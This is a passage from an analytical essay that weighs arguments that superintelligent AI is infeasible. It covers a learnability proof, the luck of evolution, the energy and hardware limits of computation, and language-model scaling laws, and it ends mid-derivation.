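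Human behaviour is highly structured. A person's chess moves obey the rules of chess, and the photographs people look at contain edges, surfaces and objects, not random dots. A learner can exploit these regularities, but the theorem does not account for them.

Guerzhoy also shows that the same proof would rule out things computers already do. ImageNet is a large collection of photographs labelled by what they show. The mathematics doesn't change if the situation is a photograph and the behaviour is its label, so the proof would imply that learning to label ImageNet pictures is intractable. But a neural network learned to do this in 2012.

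Guerzhoy's second example is harder to dismiss than ImageNet. A defender could answer that ImageNet is a narrow task with pictures of limited size, while the theorem concerns open-ended abilities. In the second example, a program has to learn whether the average brightness of a picture is above or below the midpoint of the scale. This is easy to learn for pictures of any size, yet the substitution works just as well. The proof would need to include whatever makes human behaviour harder to learn than brightness, but it doesn't.

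Van Rooij and colleagues say that their idealisations make Ingenia's problem easier than the real one, so its difficulty is a lower bound on the difficulty of building human-like AI. Perfect data and a low pass mark do make the problem easier, but the requirement to cope with every distribution makes it harder, perhaps enormously, so the result is not a lower bound.

Neerlandistiek (2024), a Dutch website about language and literature, reported a more limited theorem in its summary of an earlier talk by van Rooij. The theorem was that learning a model of human cognition from examples is NP-hard "without additional assumptions on the class of models". That condition concerns the programs that the learner considers. The theorem also needs a condition on the data, because assumptions about both make learning possible in practice.

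### Could the proof be repaired?

Anyone repairing the proof would have to define human-like behaviour mathematically and then show that learning it is hard. Guerzhoy considers several ways to do this and thinks each faces serious obstacles, though he doesn't claim that a repair is impossible.

One way is to argue that human behaviour is almost arbitrary. The paper does restrict D to distributions that a computer can sample quickly, and treats this restriction as significant. Guerzhoy replies that it excludes far too little because it still allows, for example, distributions in which people constantly produce strings of symbols that no real person would produce.

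Another way is to look for a part of human behaviour that nobody can learn from examples. People with pen and paper can follow procedures that scramble a message so thoroughly that a learner who sees only the inputs and outputs finds no pattern. If people can execute any algorithm, their behaviour might contain hard cases like those in Perfect-vs-Chance.

Guerzhoy doubts that this would be enough. If the training data include the intermediate steps people write down, or even computer code for the procedure, the procedure may become easy to learn. If the data leave out something essential, learning is certain to fail, but the failure is uninteresting. For example, nobody can predict a message encrypted with a secret random key that is as long as the message and used only once, and we wouldn't call a machine unintelligent for failing. A successful repair would need a part of human behaviour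 that matters for intelligence and is hard to learn even from complete data.

A proof would also have to account for the learner's inductive biases, the built-in tendencies that make it prefer some patterns to others. No learner does better than any other when averaged over all possible problems, so a bias that helps on one problem hurts on another. The networks that first succeeded on ImageNet look for the same small patterns in every part of a picture. This suits photographs, where the same object can appear anywhere in the frame, but would be useless for arbitrary data. Guerzhoy accepts that people may never find biases suited to AGI, but he knows of no proof that they can't.

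Applying the theorem to human beings alone raises another difficulty. The proof assumes that some program A produces human behaviour. If A exists, so does a machine that finds it very quickly, by ignoring the data and printing A. Nobody knows how to build this machine, but complexity theory measures only how long a method runs, not how long people take to discover it. A hardness theorem therefore needs a large family of possible targets. A repaired proof would have to describe a family of human-like minds and show that no fast learner could learn all of them, and even then our own minds might be among the easy ones.

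The claimed proof establishes only a theorem about universal learners, which gives a reason to doubt the claim that more data and computation will teach a machine absolutely anything. The theorem gives no estimate of the computation needed to learn what people do, which requires measurements. If human behaviour were as hard to learn as the theorem's worst distributions, a system's advantage over chance should shrink faster than any fixed power of n as situations become more complex. A steady advantage on long, unfamiliar situations would count against this, although no finite set of tests could settle what happens as n grows without limit.

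Even if the proof were repaired, it would cover only learning from human examples. A program can also learn by trial and error, as later chess programs did by playing against themselves, and it can become much better than people without resembling them. A chess program that beats every grandmaster may be poor at predicting a grandmaster's next move.

### Was evolution lucky?

Children learn to act like the people around them from some twenty years of experience, so at least one kind of learner can learn human behaviour. But a child starts with a brain shaped by evolution, so the hard part may have been finding a brain with the right biases. Evolution produced one, which suggests that the search is feasible, unless that took extraordinary luck.

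*Computation complexity of AGI design*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, argues that this is a real possibility. Its central conjecture is that any program for general intelligence has a high Levin-Kolmogorov complexity. The complexity of a piece of code x is the smallest total, among all programs that produce x, of the program's length in bits plus the logarithm of its running time. If that total is K, someone who tries programs in a sensible order needs roughly 2^K steps to find x. A total of 100 bits would mean about 10^30 steps, and 1,000 bits would put the search beyond any computer.

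The reasons given for the conjecture are mostly analogies. One is that general intelligence would be a "magic wand" that solves every problem, and mathematics often rules out tools that are too good to be true. Another is that an idealised prediction method that tries all programs up to a time limit slows down exponentially as the limit rises. One commenter objects that developers need only a program that works, not the shortest or best one, and that complexity theory is a poor guide to reaching a fixed level of intelligence. The author concedes to another commenter that human-level intelligence might be feasible with practical resources even if the computation required grows exponentially.

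The post argues that evolution could have produced human-level intelligence even if the search is as hard as claimed, because evolution almost always failed. In an infinite universe, even a wildly improbable event happens somewhere, and only the places where intelligence evolved contain anyone to wonder about it. We would find ourselves on a planet where evolution succeeded whether the odds were one in two or one in 10^100, so we can't infer the odds from our own existence.

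The timing of evolution might indicate whether it required extremely unlikely steps. If a step is extremely unlikely in any given million years, then on the rare planets where it happens before time runs out, it is about equally likely to happen early or late in the available period. Several such steps should be spread roughly evenly over that period. Earth's period is limited, since according to the post its trees will disappear in about 600 million years and its oceans in about 1.1 billion.

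This seems to conflict with how quickly modern humans developed from ape-like ancestors. The post therefore divides intelligence into an "easy" module, which natural selection can improve gradually, and a "hard" module, which appeared once, by luck, in an ancestor resembling a chimpanzee. Selection then quickly adapted the easy module to work with the hard one. On this account, engineers could build superhuman intelligence only by copying the hard module from the brain and improving the easy one around it.

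The author also says that an important easy feature evolving just before the lucky step would weaken the argument, because a nearly impossible event would be unlikely to follow so soon. The best candidate is hands, which the post dates to about 100 million years ago. If the lucky step could have come at any time between then and the end of trees, a span of 700 million years, the chance that it came in the first 100 million is about one in seven. That isn't small enough to rule out luck, but it doesn't support luck either, because an easy step could have come at the same time. The author later calls the post's treatment of this kind of reasoning "unforgivably oversimplified".

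Other animals provide better evidence, because observers will always find that their own ancestors became intelligent but will not necessarily find clever animals in other lineages. Crows and octopuses both solve new problems, and their ancestors separated from ours hundreds of millions of years ago. This suggests that evolution reaches their level of intelligence without extraordinary luck. It is weaker evidence about the step from there to human intelligence, which only one surviving lineage has taken.

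Progress in AI bears on that last step. In reply to a commenter, the author says that the hard step, if there is one, must lie beyond what existing AI software can do. So each time engineers reproduce a human ability without copying the brain, there are fewer places where the hard step could be. Computers now hold conversations and write working programs, which no chimpanzee can do. The luck argument would become more plausible if progress stopped for decades at some ability that separates humans from apes, despite much more computation and many new methods.

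Someone who thinks the hard module exists could object that today's systems benefit from it, because they learn from text that human minds produced. A machine that acquired the same broad abilities without human data would be stronger evidence that evolution wasn't lucky. But if training on human text is enough to reproduce what the hard module does, developers don't need to repeat evolution's search, even if that search succeeded by luck.

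## Physical limits and the energy argument

Running the program for a mind takes energy, regardless of how developers find that program. Physics sets a minimum on that energy, and some critics argue that the power demand alone makes superintelligence infeasible.

### The least energy a computation can use

The best-known minimum energy requirement in computing is for erasing information. A memory cell that could hold either a 0 or a 1 has two possible states, and resetting it to 0 leaves only one. The entropy of a system with W possible states is S = k ln W, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per degree. Resetting the cell therefore lowers its entropy by k ln 2. Total entropy can't fall, so the surroundings have to gain at least as much, which at temperature T means absorbing at least kT ln 2 of heat. At room temperature, about 300 degrees above absolute zero, this comes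 to 2.9 × 10^-21 joules per bit. At that minimum, one joule, roughly the energy needed to lift an apple by a metre, is enough for 3.5 × 10^20 erasures.

This minimum, named after the physicist Rolf Landauer, applies only to steps that lose information. Lloyd's *Ultimate physical limits to computation* uses the operations NOT and AND as examples. NOT turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, so its input can be recovered from its output, and it has no minimum heat release. AND returns 0 for three of its four possible pairs of inputs, so it loses information and must release heat. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that any computation can be done with reversible steps, which lose no information. Landauer's limit therefore applies to ordinary chips, which constantly erase bits, but a reversible computer could in principle go below it.

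Lloyd also derives a speed limit that applies to reversible computers. According to quantum mechanics, a system with average energy E needs at least πħ/2E seconds to change into a clearly different state, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant, 1.05 × 10^-34 joule seconds. It can therefore take at most 2E/πħ steps per second, whether one processor takes them all or a billion processors share them. For Lloyd's hypothetical one-kilogram computer, which uses its entire mass as energy, E = mc² = 9 × 10^16 joules, and the limit is 5.4 × 10^50 steps per second. He warns that nobody may ever reach it. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* gives bounds that are a thousand times tighter for parallel computation and a billion times tighter for serial computation.

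Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022, performs about 10^15 FLOP/s. Even the tightest of these limits is more than 10^20 times higher, after allowing several thousand logical steps for each FLOP. Hutter accepts that physics probably rules out infinite computation in a finite time, but he thinks present computers are so far from the physical limits that approaching those limits would still transform the world. He adds that engineering difficulties could stop progress much earlier.

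### How far silicon can improve

The limit for present technology is much lower. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates it for CMOS, the transistor technology in nearly all current chips. The estimate covers the energy lost in switching transistors, in charging the wires between them, and in current leaking through transistors that should be off.

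Ho and colleagues assume that each transistor switch uses between 3 × 10^-20 and 10^-18 joules, about ten to 350 times Landauer's minimum. A transistor needs this margin because random heat motion would otherwise corrupt the bit it holds. A simple circuit for multiplying two 4-bit numbers has about 300 transistors, and roughly a tenth of them switch during an operation. They therefore allow 30 switches per operation at best and 3,000 if the chip needs a lot of control circuitry. Together, these ranges imply between 3.3 × 10^14 and 1.1 × 10^18 operations per joule for switching alone.

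Wires are harder to improve. The charge that a given length of wire needs has barely changed in ten or twenty years, and better insulating materials could reduce it at most about fourfold. With wires and leakage included, Ho and colleagues' central estimate of the efficiency limit is 4.7 × 10^15 4-bit operations per joule, about 200 times the efficiency of chips in 2023. They aim only to be right within a factor of ten.

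An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so at full speed it performs about 1.4 × 10^12 16-bit operations per joule. If a 16-bit multiplication takes sixteen times as much circuitry as a 4-bit one, the chip is about 200 times below the estimated efficiency limit. Ho and colleagues cite research showing that the efficiency of graphics chips, which run most AI, has doubled about every 2.7 years. At that rate, chips would reach the limit in about 21 years, in the mid-2040s. The estimated limit leaves out reversible designs, so it doesn't cap the efficiency of what might replace today's chips.

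### The brain as an existence proof

A human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody knows how much computation a chip would need to do the same work. Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 report on the brain's computing power gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s for the method that counts signals between neurons and allows for what each neuron does with them. Hutter gives a narrower range, 10^15 to 10^16, which he takes from the futurist Ray Kurzweil. That range is based partly on counts of neurons and synapses and partly on a comparison between speech-recognition programs and the part of the brain that processes sound.

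| Computation to match one brain | H100 chips at full speed | Power on H100s | Power at the estimated silicon limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 FLOP/s | 0.01 | 7 W | 0.002 W |
| 10^15 FLOP/s | 1 | 700 W | 0.2 W |
| 10^17 FLOP/s | 100 | 70,000 W | 21 W |

The last column assumes that 4-bit arithmetic is precise enough. Ho and colleagues note that this matches existing estimates of the brain's precision. On the highest estimate, the best possible silicon would use about as much power as the brain does. Matching the brain on that estimate with current chips would take a hundred H100s, which use about as much power as sixty American homes. That is a lot of power for one worker but very little for a data centre.

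The brain's power use is firmer evidence than any conversion of its activity into FLOP. The brain runs on 20 watts, so human-level thought is physically possible at very low power, though this doesn't guarantee that silicon can do it with as little.

In older forum comments, Dettmers wrote that the brain packs computation many orders of magnitude more densely than any classical computer ever will, and that silicon built the same way would overheat. This is a good reason not to expect a skull-sized superintelligence, but a data centre can spread its chips out and cool them. Light in a glass fibre crosses a 300-metre building in about 1.5 millionths of a second, while the fastest nerve signals take about a thousandth of a second to travel ten centimetres. Distance alone therefore doesn't make the data centre slower than the brain, although switching equipment adds delays.

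The computing needed to run AI could still be a major constraint if the estimates in the table are far too low. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* considers a case in which each AI-controlled robot needs 10,000 high-end chips. At 700 watts per chip, each robot would need 7 megawatts, and a million robots would need nearly six times the generating capacity of the United States. Human-level machines would then exist but couldn't replace many workers.

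The comparison with the brain also applies only up to the human level, since biology offers no example of a mind far above our own. A thousand brains need only 20 kilowatts, so if superintelligence requires only many human-level minds working together at high speed, it could run on modest power. If it requires something that no number of such minds can supply, the brain's power use is not a basis for estimating its energy needs.

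### The cost of finding such a system

Before anyone can run a mind efficiently, someone has to find it, and that search also takes computation. A child's learning gives a low estimate of how much. Twenty years at 10^15 FLOP/s comes to about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, which ten thousand H100s at full speed could perform in less than a day. The estimate is low because it leaves out the evolution that produced the child's brain.

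In a 2020 report on forecasting AI, Ajeya Cotra made a high estimate by adding up the computation of animals' nervous systems over all of evolution. This "evolution anchor" is about 10^41 FLOP. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. If 10^21 animals are alive at any time, most of them tiny worms, and each has a nervous system that performs 10^4 FLOP/s, they perform about 3 × 10^41 FLOP over a billion years.

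At an H100's efficiency, 10^41 FLOP would take about 7 × 10^28 joules. All the power stations in the United States would need nearly two billion years to supply that, or more than half a million years if chips reached the estimated efficiency limit for silicon. The Sun emits 7 × 10^28 joules in about three minutes. A search of this size is therefore physically possible, but no economy of the coming decades could supply the energy for it.

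The figure may be much higher than what developers need. Evolution changes genes at random and selects for reproduction, which intelligence only sometimes helps. A training program instead calculates in which direction to adjust each number in a model, and it can learn from text that people have already written.

The estimate may also be too low. It leaves out the bodies and surroundings that tested each nervous system, and simulating those could take far more computation than simulating the nervous systems themselves. If evolution succeeded only by extraordinary luck, repeating its work once would probably fail. The inputs are also guesses, and a tenfold error in the activity of an average worm changes the total tenfold. Even an accurate total would cover only the search for human-level intelligence.

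The evolution anchor is therefore a rough upper estimate, not a strict upper bound. It is about 17 powers of ten above the estimate based on childhood, and neither physics nor biology narrows that gap much.

### Stiefel and Coggan's power estimate

Stiefel and Coggan (2023), in *A Hard Energy Use Limit of Artificial Superintelligence*, argue that even running a superintelligence would take more power than an industrial nation produces. The paper is a preprint, so it appeared without peer review. Its claim covers present semiconductor technology, and the authors think that computers built on biological principles might succeed. They multiply four quantities:

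E_ASI = E_brain × f × G × s

E_brain is the power a human brain uses, f is how many times less efficient computers are than the brain, G is the number of people the system must match, and s is the margin by which it must surpass them.

The value of f comes from the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort to simulate a mouse brain in great biological detail. Simulating ten million neurons took 270 kilowatts. Scaling up in proportion to the number of neurons gives 2.7 megawatts for a mouse brain and 2.7 gigawatts for a human one. The simulation also took more than eight hours for each second of brain activity, so Stiefel and Coggan multiply by this slowdown as well.

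For G, they assume that 1% of the world's eight billion people spend a tenth of their lives planning and coordinating, which is equivalent to eight million full-time brains. They take the margin of three from the ratio of human to chimpanzee brain size. They also work through an optimistic case, in which the system has to surpass only one person and a less detailed brain model uses a thousandth of the energy.

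| Quantity | Main case | Optimistic case |
|---|---|---|
| Power of one brain | 12 W | 12 W |
| Relative inefficiency of computers, f | 2.7 × 10^14 | 2.7 × 10^11 |
| People to match, G | 8 million | 1 |
| Margin, s | 3 | 3 |
| Published result | 7.8 × 10^22 W | 10^13 W |
| Result after correcting f | 1.9 × 10^21 W | 2.3 × 10^11 W |

The published value of f contains two arithmetic errors. Eight hours is 28,800 seconds, so the slowdown is about 3 × 10^4, but the calculation uses 3 × 10^5. And 2.7 gigawatts is 2.25 × 10^8 times 12 watts, not 9 × 10^8 times. Correcting both makes f about 42 times smaller. The power required in the main case remains absurdly large. In the optimistic case, it falls from about eight times the American generating capacity of 1.2 × 10^12 watts to about a fifth of it. This undercuts the paper's conclusion that any reasonable assumptions require more power than a large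 nation supplies.

The larger problem is the step from simulating neurons to producing intelligence. Stiefel and Coggan accept that a machine needn't copy the brain's structure, but they insist that it must do the same amount of computation. They point out that neurons process information through ion channels, changes in protein shape and gene activity, which the simple units in artificial networks omit. But a cell also uses much of this machinery to stay alive. Stiefel and Coggan deduct such upkeep when they discuss the brain's energy use, and they should also deduct it from the computation a machine has to reproduce.

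Simulating one kind of machine on another wastes energy in both directions. Multiplying two numbers on paper for a minute takes about 1,200 joules of brain energy, while an H100 uses less than 10^-12 joules for the same multiplication. By the paper's method, the chip is more than 10^15 times as efficient as the brain, and a brain that could do a chip's work would need more power than civilisation has. Both ratios reflect how poorly each machine is suited to the other's kind of work.

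In their optimistic case, Stiefel and Coggan assume that leaving out biological detail reduces the required computation by a factor of a thousand. If 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to match a brain's abilities, the reduction is a factor of about 10^11, and even at 10^17 FLOP/s it is about 10^9. Their conclusion depends on the difference between these factors and their own. A commenter in *Comments on The Singularity Is Nowhere Near* made a similar point about an earlier argument by Dettmers, writing that it would be much more reasonable if it were about whole brain emulation instead of AGI.

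The same demanding target of eight million brains, with a threefold margin, comes to 24 million brain-equivalents. Under these lower estimates, they would need about 17 gigawatts at one H100 each, or 1.4% of American generating capacity. At a hundred H100s each, they would need 1,700 gigawatts, which exceeds that capacity. At the silicon limit, even the higher estimate requires only about half a gigawatt. The energy argument could therefore hold for some definitions of superintelligence on the chips of 2022, but energy is not a lasting barrier unless the brain's computation is far above Carlsmith's range.

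### Dettmers and Fu on the end of hardware gains

Tim Dettmers's essay of December 2025 makes an engineering argument that doesn't depend on detailed brain simulations. In a passage reproduced in *Quoting Tim Dettmers* (2025), he blames much of the thinking about superintelligence on people who treat hardware and scaling as abstract ideas and forget that "computation is physical". Ordinary computers store numbers in memory that is separate from the circuits that use them, so the numbers have to travel between the two. Engineers call the resulting delay the von Neumann bottleneck.

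The energy figures that Ho and colleagues collected support him on this point. A 16-bit operation takes about 0.15 picojoules (a picojoule is 10^-12 joules), while fetching one bit from a computer's main memory takes about 5 picojoules. Fetching a 16-bit number therefore takes more than 500 times as much energy as using it once. Chips avoid most of this energy use by reusing each number they fetch, for example by answering hundreds of users at the same time. Reuse is harder when one user is waiting for one answer, because a language model has to read most of its active numbers again for each new word.

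Dettmers combines this bottleneck with the claims that graphics chips will no longer improve meaningfully and that linear progress in AI requires exponentially growing resources. These claims are, respectively, the supply and steepness premises of the case against superintelligence. If each step needs ten times as much computing as the last and chips stop improving, developers will need ten times as many chips and ten times as much electricity for the next step. The memory bottleneck is not evidence of how many such steps superintelligence would require.

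*The Reticle Limit* (Anderson, 2026) offers some support on hardware. Anderson, a blogger who once measured the templates used to print chips, examined a new generation of AI chips marketed as 30 times better. He reduces this to about 18 times by removing a one-time accounting trick, and estimates that the hardware itself improved by 47%. But if the 18-fold gain holds in practice, users still benefit from all of it, even though most of it came from something other than better silicon. A 47% gain per generation is also still exponential growth, though much slower than advertised.

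Dan Fu, who leads work on low-level chip software at Together AI, which sells computing for AI, replied within days. According to the summary of his essay in Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), leading training runs often use only about 20% of their chips' arithmetic capacity, and systems that answer users often use less than 10%. He expects better software, designed together with the hardware, to recover much of the unused capacity. He also argues that the models available when he wrote lagged behind the hardware, because developers had trained them on older chips and the largest clusters of new chips had not yet produced any models.

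Some of the unused capacity Fu describes results from the memory problem Dettmers describes. Arithmetic circuits sit idle while they wait for data, so software can recover this capacity only by moving less data or reusing it more. That is possible, but it is unlikely to raise utilization from 20% to 100%.

Fu's other main source of savings is the use of 4-bit arithmetic (FP4) instead of 8-bit or 16-bit arithmetic. Developers have since begun to use it. *DeepSeek V4 and the FP4 Inflection Point*, from an investment newsletter, describes DeepSeek V4 as among the first leading models trained with a mixture of 8-bit and 4-bit numbers, and SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeekV4 16T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance* confirms that the published weights of the Pro version mix the two. A 4-bit number takes up half as much memory as an 8-bit number, and moving it requires half as much data traffic. Developers can't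 repeat this saving many times, because a number can't have fewer than one bit.

Full use of the chips would multiply useful training computation by five, and halving the precision might double it again. Together, those savings give at most a factor of ten, equal to about 17 months of growth at fivefold a year. The semiconductor analyst Dylan Patel is more optimistic, arguing on Sequoia Capital's podcast page *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis* that twofold gains from designing models, software and chips together can multiply to a factor of 100. That would take nearly seven doublings and equal less than three years of growth at the same rate. Fu argues persuasively that developers have room for progress even if chips stop improving soon, but his argument gives much less reason to expect decades of it. Dettmers could still be right about what happens after the savings run out.

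Fu and Dettmers disagree less about what AI can already do. On The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), Fu said that AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, could already help write specialised chip software, which he considers some of the hardest programming work. Dettmers told listeners to use agents or be left behind. By September 2026, he was writing in *dlab Open Source Week* that research projects that used to take a year now take weeks and sometimes days. This is his experience, not a measurement, but faster research would also speed up the search for the savings that Fu describes.

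## Training experiments and their scaling laws

Researchers can test Dettmers's claim that linear progress in AI requires exponentially growing resources by training models of many sizes and measuring how much better the larger ones predict. The results of these experiments are the most direct evidence on the steepness premise.

### How a scaling experiment works

In a scaling experiment, researchers train models of the same design but different sizes, each on a known amount of text. They test each model on text excluded from its training and plot the losses against a resource (parameters, data or compute), with both axes logarithmic. If the points fall on a straight line, the loss follows a power law, L = kX^(-α), where L is the loss, X is the amount of the resource, k is a constant, and α is the scaling exponent, which sets how steeply the line falls. Halving the loss then takes 2^(1/α)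 times as much of the resource.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. Their models ranged from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. They trained them on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words, from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. They counted six operations per parameter per token, two to make the prediction and four to work out the correction, so one pass of the largest model over all the text takes about 2 × 10^20 FLOP.

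The losses followed power laws, with exponents of 0.076 for parameters, 0.095 for data and 0.050 for compute. Each exponent applies when nothing else is in short supply. Doubling the number of parameters cut the loss by only 5%, but the trend for compute held over eight powers of ten. Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of it flattening, though they noted that it must do so before the loss reaches zero.

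The network's shape had little effect on its loss. A model with six very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. This supports the critics, because it suggests that developers can't get a much better scaling curve just by changing a transformer's shape.

### Ord's paradox

In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), Ord argues that these graphs show very poor returns. On the compute graph, a millionfold increase in compute only halves the loss, from 6 to 3. If accuracy is defined as one divided by the loss, the required compute grows as the 20th power of accuracy, the required data as about the 11th, and the required number of parameters as about the 13th.

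Growth like a^20 is polynomial, so the problem is tractable by the usual definition. Ord replies that this definition works well partly because powers in computer science are rarely above 3, and that few people would call a problem with a power of 20 tractable. He told 80,000 Hours that "probably it's game over" after another halving or two of the error.

Ord thinks the developers had reasons to scale up. They saw that a large company could pay for training runs thousands of times bigger than any before, and that the results might be worth far more than they cost. Training compute rose about 70-fold from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and again from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and each model was visibly more capable than the last. A small gain in accuracy could also bring a large financial return. Ord also takes the human mind's ability to learn without a whole internet of text as a sign that some other way of learning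 scales much better.

### The Chinchilla formula

The power law that Kaplan and colleagues fitted has no floor, so it implies that enough compute would make text perfectly predictable. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models, with between 70 million and over 16 billion parameters, and fitted a formula that includes the irreducible loss:

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

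N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The second term is the penalty for a model that is too small, and the third is for too little data. DeepMind used these results to build Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94, for Chinchilla.

The gap between Chinchilla and a perfect predictor is therefore about 0.25. Halving both reducible terms takes 2^(1/0.34), or 7.7, times as many parameters and 2^(1/0.28), or 11.9, times as many tokens. Compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, so it has to grow about 91-fold to lower the total loss from 1.94 to only 1.81. No amount of compute could halve the total loss, because half of 1.94 is 0.97, which is far below the floor.

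In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues reconstructed the data from the graphs in DeepMind's paper, refitted the formula and got different numbers. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) gives their exponents as 0.35 for parameters and 0.37 for data, each ±0.02. With those values, halving the gap takes about 47 times the compute. Besiroglu's team also estimated a higher floor, about 1.82. That is 0.13 above the original estimate, or about half of the gap that the original formula leaves for Chinchilla, so the distance to perfect prediction is much less certain than two decimal places would imply.

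*Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* also derives exponents from a theory of how natural data form clusters. It predicts that the data exponent could reach 0.5. With that data exponent and a parameter exponent still at 0.35, halving the gap would take about 29 times the compute. Nobody has yet shown that a language model can scale this way.

| Fitted law | What is halved | Increase needed |
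|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues, parameters | Total loss | 9,100 times the parameters |
| Kaplan and colleagues, data | Total loss | 1,500 times the tokens |
| Kaplan and colleagues, compute | Total loss | 1,050,000 times the compute |
| Chinchilla, 2022 | Gap above the floor | 91 times the compute |
| Chinchilla data, refitted in 2024 | Gap above the floor | 47 times the compute |

Researchers still disagree about how to fit these curves. One popular method fixes a compute budget, trains models of several sizes within it, fits a parabola to their losses and takes the lowest point as the best size. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) reports systematic biases in this method. The true curve is lopsided whenever the exponents for parameters and data differ, so the lowest point of a symmetrical parabola can give the wrong model size. This error leads developers to divide their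 compute badly between model size and data. It matters less to the critics' argument, which depends on how slowly the loss falls even when developers divide compute well.

### One curve, several descriptions

In the Chinchilla formula, the compute needed to reach a given gap between a model's loss and the lowest achievable loss grows as the inverse of that gap raised to the power 1/0.34 + 1/0.28, or about 6.5. Compute is therefore polynomial in 1/gap. If capability is instead measured by how many times the gap has halved, each halving multiplies compute by about 91, so compute grows exponentially with capability.

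| Halvings of Chinchilla's gap | Gap | Loss | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.247 | 1.94 | 5.9 × 10^23 |
| 1 | 0.123 | 1.81 | 5.4 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 0.062 | 1.75 | 4.9 × 10^27 |
| 3 | 0.031 | 1.72 | 4.5 × 10^29 |

If the supply of compute grows fivefold a year, every halving takes the same 2.8 years. Dettmers is therefore right that steady progress on this scale needs exponentially growing resources. But the growth is not super-exponential, because each halving multiplies the compute required by the same factor.

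Ord is also correct that the Chinchilla curve is even worse than a polynomial, because he measures accuracy as one divided by the total loss. The loss has a floor of 1.69, so this accuracy can never exceed 0.59, and the compute required grows without limit as a model approaches that value. The same happens on any test with a highest possible score that models approach but never reach. This growth would be an obstacle to superintelligence only if superintelligence required almost perfect prediction of what people write, and no scaling experiment tests whether it does.

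### The wall that Coveney and Succi describe

*The wall confronting large language models* (Coveney and Succi, 2025) compares training with scientific simulation. In simulations that rely on random sampling, the error usually falls as the square root of the number of samples, so cutting the error tenfold takes a hundred times the work, which scientists already consider demanding. With an exponent of 0.1, which Coveney and Succi call generous for language models, the same reduction would take 10^10 times the resources. With the exponent of 0.05 for compute, it would take 10^20 times.

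"The wall confronting large language models" concludes that bringing language models up to the standards of science is "intractable by any reasonable measure". "Intractable" here means that nobody could afford it. It can't have its usual meaning in complexity theory, that the cost grows faster than any polynomial, because a power law with a fixed exponent is polynomial.

Coveney and Succi define the wall in their title as the point where the exponent changes sign and additional resources make the result worse. Their example is a computer that estimates the slope of a curve from two nearby points. Moving the points closer together improves the estimate until the difference between them is so small that rounding errors swamp it, and after that the estimate gets worse. Coveney and Succi accept that language models have not reached such a point, but argue that this hardly matters because returns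 are already too low to sustain.

One proposed explanation for the low exponents is the way networks learn. A network that turns ordinary bell-curve inputs into outputs with many extreme values can represent complicated patterns, but extreme values take far more data to estimate accurately. Large data sets also contain many accidental correlations. The explanation is plausible but qualitative, and it doesn't predict the exponent's value.

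An exponent of 0.1 looks better in their own comparison with other methods. They treat a text of 100 words as a point in a space of 1,000 dimensions. A standard method that divides this space into a grid would need 100th-order accuracy to achieve an exponent of 0.1, while such methods usually have second-order accuracy. Language models therefore improve slowly by the standards of three-dimensional physics, but much faster than a usual grid method would in 1,000 dimensions.

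### The dispute over the floor

Critics made two replies. One is that loss is not an error in the physicist's sense, because developers don't try to reduce it to zero and often stop training early to keep the model from memorising its training text. The other, from Yizhou Liu, Ziming Liu and Jeff Gore, is that exponents of 0.05 to 0.1 are too low because the fits ignore the floor. Subtracting the floor, as the Chinchilla formula does, gives exponents of about a third.

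Succi, Coveney and Hansen (2026), in *On the Smallness of the Large Language Models Scaling Exponents*, answer both. They say that a numerical method lacks a basic scientific virtue if its error doesn't tend to zero, but they are willing to drop that point and argue from efficiency alone. They call the floor a "pedestal" and calculate how quickly the total loss falls when the pedestal is included. Let p be the pedestal's share of the loss at the smallest scale, with the rest shrinking with an exponent of 1/3. The pedestal makes up most of the loss once the scale passes ((1 − p)/p)^3. This is 729 for p = 0.1 and about a million for p = 0.01, both tiny compared with modern training runs. Beyond that scale the total loss has a low effective exponent, so they conclude that scaling remains inefficient even with the critics' correction.

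The algebra is right, but it doesn't support the conclusion. With p = 0.1 and a scale of one million, the total loss is 0.109, of which 0.100 is the floor. Doubling the scale removes 21% of the loss above the floor but only 1.7% of the total, so the effective exponent is below 0.03. This exponent keeps falling as the model improves and would reach zero, its worst value, for a perfect predictor, so it is a poor guide to whether further effort is worthwhile.

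Even with the floor subtracted, reducing Chinchilla's gap tenfold takes 10^6.5, or about three million, times the compute. If compute grew fivefold a year, an increase that large would take more than nine years. But it is about 13 powers of ten smaller than the 10^20 in the original argument.

### Why the exponents are small

Succi and colleagues also adopt an explanation by Utkarsh Sharma and Jared Kaplan, who link the exponent to the dimension of the data. This is the number of independent coordinates needed to say where a typical example lies among all the examples that might occur. The link comes from a geometrical argument:

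1. Divide a d-dimensional cube of side 1 into N small cubes. Each has a side of s = N^(-1/d).
2. Inside each small cube, approximate a smooth function by a flat sloping surface. The error is proportional to s².
3. If the loss is the square of the error, it is proportional to s⁴, which equals N^(-4/d).

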